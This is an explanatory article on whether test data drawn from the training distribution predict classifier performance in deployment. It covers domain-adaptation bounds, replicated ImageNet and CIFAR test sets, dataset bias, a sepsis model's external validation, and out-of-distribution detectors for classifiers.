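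The 1% error rate is measured on the same distribution that supplied the examples, so an instance too rare to appear in training is also too rare to cause many errors later. This is why Valiant could leave the distribution otherwise unrestricted.

He illustrates the idea with an urn of marbles. If the urn holds S types of marble, then with more than 99% probability, a sample of 200 × (S + ln 100) draws will miss only types that together make up less than 1% of the urn. For 182 types, the number of labels in the wildlife data, that is about 37,300 draws, however common or rare each type is. But the guarantee does not cover a second urn, which could consist entirely of types that the sample missed. Similarly, a species that almost never passes the training cameras may be the most common animal in another forest.

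Valiant accepted this limit. He wrote that the behaviour of the learned program on "unnatural inputs is irrelevant", because teacher and learner need to agree only on inputs that occur naturally. This position is sensible as long as those inputs stay the same.

Blumer et al. (1989) extended Valiant's model using the convergence results of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and kept the assumption that test data come from the training distribution. The textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* states it explicitly as a numbered assumption. Geisa and colleagues observe that earlier definitions of learning often left it implicit. *Investigating the Distribution Assumptions in the Pac Learning Model* calls it the "distribution-invariance assumption" and questions it.

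### What a different deployment distribution can do

The risk in deployment is the risk on P plus whatever difference the change of distribution makes:

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + (R_Q(f) − R_P(f))

A test set from P estimates the first term and provides no information about the second. The second term cannot exceed the total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), which is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. The proof takes one line for the 0-or-1 loss. "The classifier makes an error" is an event with probability R_P(f) under P and R_Q(f) under Q, so the gap between the two risks is at most the largest gap for any event. The same limit holds for every loss between 0 and 1:

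R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + TV(P, Q)

Suppose a classifier has 3% error on P, and 5% of the inputs in deployment come from somewhere else. The other 95% contribute 0.95 × 3% = 2.85% to the error rate. If the classifier gets all the unfamiliar inputs wrong, they add 5%, for a total of 7.85%. If it gets them all right, the total is 2.85%. The general bound is slightly higher, at 8%, because it doesn't account for the unfamiliar inputs replacing some of the familiar ones.

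A larger test set from P would measure the 3% more precisely but would not show where between 2.85% and 7.85% the deployment error lies. More training data from P has the same limitation. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version of the bound for trained classifiers that adds three terms to the lowest risk attainable on P. One shrinks as the training set grows. More data from P does not reduce the other two, which are the average difference between the labelling rules of P and Q and the total variation distance between their input distributions.

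Total variation distance often gives a far too pessimistic bound on error. If the background of every photo identifies its camera, no photo from a new camera could have come from a training camera. The distance is then 1, its maximum, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. In *WILDS*, accuracy was only about four points lower at the new cameras than at the training cameras.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give two reasons to look for a better measure than total variation distance. Nobody can estimate that distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts every difference between P and Q, including those that could never affect the errors of the kind of classifier in use.

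### Why P and Q need some connection

No better measure can help if P and Q are allowed to differ in any way. Suppose that the labels are yes and no, and that none of the deployment inputs could occur under P. Two worlds could then have the same P and the same deployment inputs, but opposite labels for those inputs. The training data are the same in both worlds, so a learner produces the same classifier in both. That classifier labels each deployment input correctly in exactly one of the two worlds, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and in at least one world it does no better than a coin toss. Collecting unlabelled inputs from deployment would not help, because they are also the same in both worlds.

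It is tempting to reply that the rule from input to label stays the same, as in covariate shift. But P gives no rule for inputs that it never produces, so both worlds are consistent with covariate shift. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general result for learners without labelled examples from Q. They considered three assumptions:

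- the inputs from P and Q have similar distributions;
- some classifier in the set of candidates has a low error rate on both;
- the shift is a covariate shift.

If the first or the second is missing, the other two do not guarantee success. They also examined the common remedy of giving more weight to training examples that resemble the deployment inputs. They found that reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks look the same to the learner.

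The domain-adaptation bound of Ben-David and colleagues turns the first two assumptions into quantities. Let H be the set of candidate classifiers, for a problem with two labels. Then for every f in H,

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

Here ½ d(P, Q) is the largest difference between P and Q in how often any two classifiers in H disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on P and Q that a single classifier in H can achieve.

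The proof compares f with that best joint classifier, f*. f can be wrong on Q only where f* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on Q is at most their disagreement rate on P plus ½ d(P, Q). They can disagree on P only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on P is at most R_P(f) + R_P(f*). The bound is the sum of R_Q(f*), ½ d(P, Q), R_P(f) and R_P(f*).

Suppose f has 3% error on P and disagreement rates change by at most 4 points between P and Q. If the best joint classifier has 1% error on P and 2% on Q, λ is 3%, and the bound on f's error on Q is 3% + 4% + 3% = 10%. The bound is useful only when the change in disagreement rates and λ are both small.

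The distance d(P, Q) can be estimated from unlabelled inputs, which is its main advantage over total variation distance. Engineers train another classifier to tell inputs from P and Q apart, and the better it does, the larger the estimated distance. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the bound is still loose, because the distance takes the worst case over every pair of classifiers in H, not just pairs that include the trained one.

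No such estimate exists for λ without labels from Q. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on current users' email and applied to a new user. The filter should work for the new user if people generally agree on what spam is. But if the new user wants newsletters that everyone else reports as spam, no single filter can suit both the new user and the current ones, and λ is large even if their emails are identical.

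An engineer can make inputs from P and Q look more alike, for instance by training a network to compute features that don't reveal which distribution an input came from. This shrinks the estimated distance, but it can raise λ if the discarded information mattered for the labels. In *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao and colleagues (2019) constructed a counterexample showing that such features and low error on P don't guarantee low error on Q.

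Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* proves that, even under very strong assumptions about how P and Q are related, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. It also describes cases where most of that data can be unlabelled inputs from Q, which are much cheaper to collect than labelled ones.

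### Why evaluators split their data at random

Splitting a data set at random avoids all these difficulties because it makes the training and test parts exchangeable.

Cost is another reason. Someone has already paid to label the collected data, so holding back a tenth of it for testing adds little cost. A test set from deployment needs new labels, and before release there may be no deployment data to sample. Labels can also be slow to arrive. A bank that makes a two-year loan may have to wait two years to find out whether the customer repays it.

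A fixed test split also lets researchers compare results. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 200 of 10,000 test photos, with the first right on 130 of them and the second right on the other 70. Photos that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy, which is 0.6 points with a standard error of about 0.14 points, so the first is very probably better on P. If the classifiers had been tested on separate sets of photos, sampling noise could easily have hidden a difference this small.

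None of these reasons concerns deployment. Researchers shuffle and split the data after collecting them, so anything missing from the collection is missing from both the training and test sets. If an ecologist collects photos only in the dry season and splits them at random, the test error will be a sound estimate of the classifier's error in the dry season, even if the classifier fails completely in the rainy season.

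### Hand's objection

Hand (2006) argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that this gap between test and deployment is usual. He suspected the assumption that training data represent future cases is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

His main evidence comes from records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a major UK bank between 1993 and 1997. Of these customers, 8.86% turned out to be bad risks. He fitted a classification rule to data from just before this period and tracked its error rate over time. The rule never changed, so he attributed its worsening performance to changes in the customers. He notes that lenders replace such rules every few months for this reason.

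In a second experiment with the same records, Hand fitted a decision tree and a simpler linear rule to the odd-numbered customers among the first 5,000, then applied both to even-numbered customers up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at first, but its advantage began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank would have had to wait two years to learn how the first 5,000 loans ended, and by then it would have been considering roughly its 40,000th customer. It would therefore have started using the tree just as the tree's advantage was fading.

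Hand argues that a more elaborate classifier gains its extra accuracy from finer details of the training distribution, and that these are less likely to last than broad patterns. If he is right, the 0.6-point difference in the example above could be real on P but still be a poor reason to prefer the first classifier. Data from one bank's loans can't establish how often this happens elsewhere.

Data can also be unrepresentative from the start. Patients at one clinic differ from patients at another in age, wealth and how ill they are when they seek treatment. The problem is harder for banks, because they learn who repays only among the applicants they accepted. A random split of those customers gives no direct information about the applicants they turned away, although the next rule will have to judge similar people. Hand grants that selection does no harm if it depends only on measured variables,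 those variables include everything that predicts the outcome, and the classifier estimates the outcome probabilities with a model of the right form, but he thinks it would be risky to claim that all three conditions held.

Hand disputes the use of the test-set estimate as a forecast, not the mathematics behind it. The estimate of his loan rule's risk on P could have been excellent, and it would have remained correct for the customers of that earlier period. His claim about how often such forecasts fail is a suspicion, based largely on an industry where advertising, prices and competition keep changing who applies.

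Other tasks are more stable. People's handwriting, for example, presumably changes more slowly than their borrowing. Vapnik reports that successive methods reduced the error rate from 5.1% to 3.3% on a test set of 2,007 handwritten zip-code digits. In *Rejoinder*, his reply to commentators on the paper, Hand accepted that sophisticated methods had made real progress in zip-code reading, and supposed that its distributions are fairly static.

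If the data are likely to drift, an evaluator can hold out the most recent data instead of a random part. The test error then includes some of the effect of change over time, but the model is trained without the newest examples. For two-year loans, though, even the newest loans with known outcomes were mostly made two years ago.

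## How well does the assumption hold when it is checked?

Hand based his suspicion largely on one bank's loans. Researchers have since checked the assumption in several other ways. The most direct is to collect a second test set by the same procedure and see whether classifiers get the same score on it.

### Rebuilding two test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 photos for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The makers of CIFAR-10 had drawn photos from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million small images from the web, and paid students to pick out the correctly labelled ones. Recht and colleagues drew new photos from the same collection, and two of them did the selection themselves, following the students' original instructions. For ImageNet, they took photos uploaded to the website Flickr in roughly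 the same period as the originals and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the labels.

Every classifier did worse on the new photos. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 classifier went from 98.4% to 95.5%, nearly tripling its error rate. The best ImageNet classifier, state of the art in 2018, went from 82.9% to 72.2%.

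Let P be the distribution behind the old test set and P′ the distribution behind the new one. The rise in a classifier's error then has three parts:

new error − old error = (R_P − old error) + (R_P′ − R_P) + (new error − R_P′)

The first part of the drop in accuracy is the amount by which the old test set overstates the classifier's accuracy. Many researchers would have blamed this part, because people had tuned classifiers on the same test photos for almost a decade, and the classifiers might have come to suit those photos in particular. The second part comes from the difference between the two distributions. The third is random sampling error in the new test set, which is too small to matter here because 10,000 photos give a margin of about one percentage point.

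If so, later classifiers should have lost more, because their designers had the results of more tuning to build on. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. They fitted straight lines to the accuracies, in percent:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. This is good evidence that years of competition on one test set had produced real progress. It doesn't rule out every effect of tuning because, as Recht and colleagues point out, the pattern would look the same if tuning had raised every classifier's score on the old test set by the same amount.

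That leaves a difference between the distributions as the likely cause, and Recht and colleagues showed how easily one arises for ImageNet. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidate photos and removed wrong labels from all three. The sets differed only in the rule for choosing photos, which was based on each photo's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the class in question.

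| Photos chosen (Recht and colleagues) | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original photos | 73% | −11.8 |
| With a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 |
| With the highest frequency in each class | 93% | +2.1 |

The choice of rule changed the average accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks, excluding the oldest ones. In the last row, accuracy went up even though the distribution differed, so a different distribution is not always a harder one. This is a counterexample to the claim in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) that a model trained in the standard way will perform poorly when the test distribution differs from the training distribution.

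### Why the new ImageNet photos were harder

The large drop in the first row is puzzling, because those photos were supposed to be as easy to recognise as the originals. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to the way the photos were matched to the originals for difficulty.

Recht and colleagues had estimated each selection frequency from about ten workers. Suppose eight out of ten approve an original ImageNet photo, and eight out of ten also approve a new candidate from Flickr. The original had already passed a similar check years before, so it is probably at least that good. The candidate comes from a pool with many mediocre photos, so there is a fair chance that it is one of them and got its eight approvals by luck. Another ten workers would probably approve the original more often.

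Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with two-headed ones. If you toss every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that come up heads each time, their records will be identical to those of the two-headed coins, but about half of their next tosses will be tails.

They also worked out the size of the effect in a simple model. The Flickr pool has selection frequencies that follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters α and β. The original photos follow a similar curve shifted towards higher values. If n workers rate each candidate, the matched set turns out to be a mixture, with

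weight on the original distribution = n / (n + α + β)

and the rest of the weight on the unfiltered Flickr pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the weight on the original distribution is 10/14, or 71%. Forty workers would raise it to 91%, and no finite number would raise it to 100%.

To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each photo again. The originals averaged 85.2% and the rebuilt set 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Both averages rose, probably because the new study admitted only workers with good records, but the originals now scored higher than the rebuilt set. After weighting the rebuilt set to match the originals and correcting for the remaining noise, Engstrom and colleagues estimated the average accuracy drop at 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, instead of 11.7. They also repeated the original matching with five workers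 per photo instead of ten, and the uncorrected drop grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts.

The correction changed the slope of the ImageNet line from 1.13 in their data to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. So later ImageNet classifiers may not have improved more on the new photos than on the old ones. The argument against overfitting still holds, because a slope of 1 means that each point gained on the old photos carried over to the new ones.

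The ImageNet experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed about whether a test score can be reproduced on the same distribution. With a careful enough replication, most of the score probably can be. The experiment is still very relevant to deployment, because a small change in how people filtered photos lowered these classifiers' scores by several points, and the user of a classifier usually has nobody to filter out the confusing photos first. The reanalysis doesn't cover CIFAR-10, where Recht and colleagues had not matched selection frequencies, though they did find that the new CIFAR-10 photos were not significantly harder for people on average.

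### Telling data sets apart

Rebuilding a test set takes months of labelling. Training a classifier to tell two data sets apart is an easier way to check whether they come from the same distribution, and it needs no class labels. The classifier is trained on equal numbers of photos from P and Q to predict the source of each photo. If P and Q are the same, a photo contains no information about its source, so no classifier can have an expected accuracy above 50% on photos it has not seen. With 10,000 held-out photos, accuracy will rarely exceed 51% by chance, so an accuracy of 55% would be very strong evidence that the distributions differ.

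The accuracy also gives a lower limit on the total variation distance. Let A be the set of photos that the classifier attributes to P. Its expected accuracy a is

a = ½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A)) ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P, Q)

so TV(P, Q) ≥ 2a − 1. If the classifier names the right source 80% of the time, the distance is at least 0.6. The reverse inference doesn't work. A classifier that stays at 50% may just be too weak to find the difference.

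*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) describes a game called "Name That Dataset", in which the player guesses which of 12 collections an image came from. Object recognition researchers used these collections, which included Caltech 101, PASCAL 2007 and ImageNet, as samples of the visual world. If all 12 had been fair samples, nobody could have told them apart. But a simple classifier using basic measurements of each image named the right collection far more often than the one time in 12 expected from guessing.

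Those collections were small by current standards, but a network can also tell larger and more varied ones apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with YFCC, CC and DataComp, three collections with between 12 million and a billion images from the web. They trained a network on a million images from each. The network named the right source for 84.7% of held-out images, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers, all with a background in machine learning, averaged 45.4%, although they could look through the labelled training images for as long as they liked. By an argument like the one above, an accuracy of 84.7% with three sources means that each collection is at a distance of at least about 0.77 from one of the other two.

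As a control, Liu and He also divided one collection at random into three pretend data sets and trained a network to tell them apart. With few enough images, the network memorised the training set perfectly, but its accuracy on held-out images was about 33%, which is no better than chance. Networks do better than chance when the data sets were collected separately.

It is less clear what the network used to tell the collections apart. Liu and He thought it had learned something about content, because it still did well after they blurred the images, added noise or changed the colours. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found a more mundane explanation. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing an image to a standard size leaves faint traces. They gave networks trained on the same task 1,000 computer-generated textures with no meaningful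 content. When the textures started at 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks classified 75% to 83% of them as DataComp images. They also trained networks only on the distortion that resizing introduces, with the image itself subtracted. Those networks reached 88% to 89% accuracy, higher than networks trained on the images.

Collections with different image sizes still have different distributions. But traces of resizing may not affect a model that names animals, in which case the distance of 0.77 would be no reason to expect more errors.

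Saleknia and Sabokrou go further and argue that the collections hardly differ in content. They represented each image with features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and used an algorithm to sort the images into three clusters. The clusters matched the true sources for only 47% of images. This test is weak on its own because clustering picks up the largest groupings in the data, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, and can miss differences between the collections that appear within each grouping. A linear classifier trained on the same features reached 66.9% accuracy. Some of that accuracy could again come from traces of resizing, so it is still unclear how much the content differs.

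### Test sets that match too well

A random split can also make the test set too similar to the training set, by putting nearly the same photo in both. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, looked for such near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. For every test photo, they used a network's features to find the closest training photo. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, until 20 in a row were unrelated.

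"Do We Train on Test Data? Purging CIFAR of Near-Duplicates" reports that 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photos and 10% of the CIFAR-100 ones have duplicates in the training set. Most are the same shot with different cropping or colours. ResNet-110, a standard network, made no errors on the duplicated CIFAR-10 photos, compared with 5.3% on the whole test set. On CIFAR-100, its error rate was 2.9% on the duplicated photos and 26.1% overall.

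Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new photos from Tiny Images and retested six networks. The average error rate rose by 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The ranking stayed the same except that two networks with almost equal scores swapped places on CIFAR-10.

Duplicates therefore explain little of the drop that Recht and colleagues saw. Both teams tested a network design called Wide ResNet-28-10, which lost 0.36 points when Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates and 6.2 points on the rebuilt test set. Even the 0.36-point loss may be partly due to the replacement photos, which were probably harder than the photos around them, although Barz and Denzler chose them with care. ResNet-110 made about 51 more errors after they replaced some 325 photos, so it got at least 16% of the replacements wrong, three times its usual rate.

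Duplicates between training and test data matter less when they are rare. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that near-duplicates shared by a very large training collection and several standard test sets barely affected the results. The problem can be more serious for language models, because their training text may contain the benchmark questions themselves.

Duplicates are an extreme case of grouped data. Suppose a hospital has ten scans from each of 1,000 patients and puts a random tenth of the scans in the test set. For any test scan, the chance that none of the same patient's other nine scans are in the training set is about 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. A network that learns to recognise a patient's anatomy can then recall the diagnosis from training instead of looking for signs of disease. Its test score will be high but will be a poor measure of how well it diagnoses new patients.

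As with bursts from a camera trap, the remedy is to put all of a patient's scans on the same side of the split. The hospital needs this split if it will use the network on new patients. If it will use the network only for follow-up scans of existing patients, a random split is closer to the real task.

The same reasoning applies to place and time. A random split of all the wildlife photos would have hidden the gap that Koh and colleagues found between the training cameras and new ones. Splitting by patient within one hospital does not test a model on data from other hospitals, whose scanners and patients may differ. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite work by Wachinger and colleagues, who identified which data set a brain scan came from with 71.5% accuracy.

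### A sepsis model in use

Hospitals offer a harder check because they use models on patients the developers never saw. Epic Systems' electronic health record software includes a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total to a probability.

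*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. This means that a random hospitalisation with sepsis got a higher score than a random one without it only 63% of the time.

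Suppose the scores for hospitalisations with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches half the sepsis cases would then also flag 32% of the other hospitalisations. In 1,000 hospitalisations, 70 of them with sepsis, doctors would get 35 correct alerts and about 297 false ones.

The lower score at Michigan may partly reflect differences between Michigan's patients and Epic's, but the two teams also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The same patient can have a different correct label under each definition, so this is concept shift. It would have lowered the score to some extent even if the patients had been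 identical. Scoring the same Michigan hospitalisations under both definitions would show how much of the gap each difference explains.

Later evidence suggests that the patients matter too. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study across several hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, multiple conditions and cancer were more common. If the researchers measured performance by AUC, the higher rate of sepsis can't fully explain the drop, because AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of patients with sepsis. The patients within the septic and non-septic groups must also have differed between hospitals, perhaps because people with cancer or several illnesses can look septic when they are not.

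### Does a better test score mean better performance elsewhere?

A test score that is too high can still be useful for choosing between models if the model that does better on the test set also does better in use. The results of Recht and colleagues are encouraging because accuracy on the old test sets predicted accuracy on the new ones so well.

They offer a simple model of why. Suppose each photo has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets the photo right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Averaging over photos gives

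accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to both sides puts accuracy on the probit scale, where it equals (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1). This is linear in skill on any test set, so classifiers' accuracies on two test sets lie on a straight line when plotted on this scale. If the photos in the second set are harder by a fixed amount but equally varied, every classifier loses the same amount on this scale.

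The CIFAR-10 results fit this surprisingly well.

| CIFAR-10 classifier (accuracies from Recht and colleagues) | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.44 |
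| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

Recht and colleagues took the smaller drops of better classifiers as a sign that robustness improves with accuracy, but this improvement nearly disappears on the probit scale. The better classifiers may have lost fewer points because fewer photos were near the limit of their ability. Recht and colleagues present the model behind this explanation as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

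Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported in *Accuracy on the Line* strong correlations of this kind across many models and kinds of shift, including the move to new cameras in the wildlife data. They found a weaker correlation for tissue images from different hospitals. Where the correlation is strong, an engineer who knows the slope and intercept of the line can predict a new model's accuracy on Q from its accuracy on P, but fitting the line requires labelled data from Q.

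*Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that researchers usually judge such a line by R², the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. The paper studies models trained on tabular data and warns that uncurated text embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model computes from text) can produce spurious predictions of performance under distribution shift.

A high R² can mislead. Suppose ten models all score around 91% on P, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and around 75% on Q, with a standard deviation of 3 points and no relation between the two scores. Adding one broken model that scores 20% on both raises R² from 0 to about 0.97, because most of the variation is now the gap between the broken model and the other ten, and a straight line fits that gap well. The high R² doesn't help anyone choose among the ten usable models.

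### Equal scores, different behaviour

Practitioners often choose among models with similar scores, and the test set may not show which is better. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained models that differed only in details such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters. The models did almost equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, but their performance differed on tests that imitated conditions in use. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

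This can happen when two clues appear together in the training data. If every hippo in the training photos stands next to water, a classifier can learn to recognise either hippos or water. Both versions will get the hippos in the test split right, but only the first will recognise a hippo on dry land.

The clues don't have to coincide perfectly. Suppose 2% of the training cameras' photos are foggy. One classifier gets 5% of photos wrong in any weather. Another gets 4% of clear photos and 54% of foggy ones wrong, so its overall error rate on the training cameras' photos is also 0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 54% = 5%. At a site where 40% of the photos are foggy, the first classifier's error rate is still 5%, but the second's is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 54% = 24%.

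A larger test set from the same cameras would only confirm that the two classifiers score the same overall. Scoring them separately by weather would show a clear difference. About 200 of 10,000 test photos would be foggy, and one classifier would make around 10 errors on those while the other would make 108. But the ecologist would have to suspect beforehand that fog mattered and record which photos were foggy.

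## How do runtime monitors use the assumption?

The ecologist could install a runtime monitor, a component that accepts or rejects each photo while the classifier is in use, and would not have to guess in advance that fog will matter. One common type, the OOD detector, flags unusual photos for the ecologist to check by hand.

To build a detector, an engineer fits a description of normal data to the training set, uses it to score new inputs, and sets a threshold on held-out data. The engineer then measures how well the scores separate normal data from a chosen OOD set.

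### Scoring an input

Many detectors take their description of normal data from the classifier itself, which has already learned from the training set. For each class k, a classifier network computes a number f_k(x), called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(k|x) = e^(f_k(x)) / Σ_j e^(f_j(x))

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these as the score. It is now known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

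MSP(x) = max_k p(k|x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) tends to be lower for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and for inputs the classifier gets wrong. They also warned against reading it as a measure of confidence, since their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. The score was still useful because real digits usually scored even higher.

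Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the MSP with a quantity called the energy, and flagged inputs whose energy is too high:

E(x) = −log Σ_k e^(f_k(x))

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one photo logits of 10, 2 and 1 and another photo logits of 5, −3 and −4. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both photos have an MSP of 0.9995, but their energies are about −10 and −5. Liu and colleagues show a similar real example, in which a CIFAR-10 photo and an SVHN photo of a house number have MSPs of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

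"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that energy is aligned with the probability density of the input. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same number to all of a photo's logits changes its energy but leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. Support for using energy as a score therefore has to come from experiments.

The Mahalanobis score uses the network's features z instead of its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average feature vector μ_k of each class in the training set, along with one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

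M(x) = max_k −(z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

This amounts to modelling the features of each class as a Gaussian and asking how probable the new features are under the closest one.

### Setting the threshold

Liu and colleagues choose the threshold so that the detector accepts a high fraction of in-distribution inputs, commonly 95%. The engineer finds this threshold using a calibration set of n photos. These photos come from the same source as the training photos, but the network did not train on them, and they don't need labels.

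Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that works with any score. If low scores indicate strange inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score no higher than x) / (n + 1)

The detector flags x if p(x) is at most some level t, such as 0.05.

Suppose there are 99 calibration photos and the new photo comes from the same distribution. The 100 photos are then exchangeable, so the new photo's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the lowest) to 100. Leaving ties aside, its p-value is its rank divided by 100, so the probability that the p-value is at most 0.05 is 5%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score. A score that ignored the photo and returned a random number would also produce 5% false alarms, but it would catch only 5%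 of OOD photos.

With n calibration photos, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 photos. An engineer who can tolerate only one false alarm in 1,000 photos needs at least 999 calibration photos.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. If the photos are independent, the false-alarm rate varies between sets of 99 with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, so an unlucky engineer could end up with 9%. With 9,999 photos, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 points. Bates and colleagues also construct more cautious p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of engineers, say 90%, though these sometimes detect fewer outliers.

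### Measuring the detector

The usual summary is the AUC, which papers on OOD detection write as AUROC, for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve".

The other common metric is the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) explains that researchers usually count in-distribution inputs as the positive class. FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) treats anomalies as positive instead, so the same phrase means the rate of false alarms when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. A detector that guesses at random scores about 95% under either convention.

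*OOD-RL-Bench* points out that AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. A detector with a higher AUROC can therefore perform worse at the threshold in use. Liu and colleagues compared MSP and energy on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with six other image sets as OOD data.

| OOD set (Liu and colleagues) | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
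| LSUN-Crop (scenes) | 30.8% | 8.3% | 95.7% | 98.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 48.5% | 35.6% | 91.9% | 91.0% |
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 88.5% | 85.2% |
| Average of all six | 51.0% | 33.0% | 90.9% | 91.9% |

Energy has the better FPR95 in every row, but MSP has the better AUROC for house numbers and textures. The choice of OOD set matters more than the choice of score. With the same network and threshold, the energy detector missed 8% of one set and 53% of another. The network matters too. When Lee and colleagues used a different one, MSP missed 68% of house numbers instead of 48%.

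### In-distribution by decree

Calculating either figure requires deciding which test inputs are in-distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel counted every example in the held-out test split as in-distribution, and used other data sets and random noise as OOD examples. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and says they re-purposed existing data sets because earlier work had often relied on low-quality or proprietary ones. Lee and colleagues likewise treated the training data set as in-distribution and every other data set as OOD.

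The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to inspect images, and it is sound for the test split as long as the split is random. But the benchmark's labels then record which data set an image came from, so a detector can do well by recognising the data set. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) separates the part of a reported gain in detection that remains when the OOD data set is changed from the part that disappears. An engineer who wants to detect new species can expect only the part that remains to carry over.

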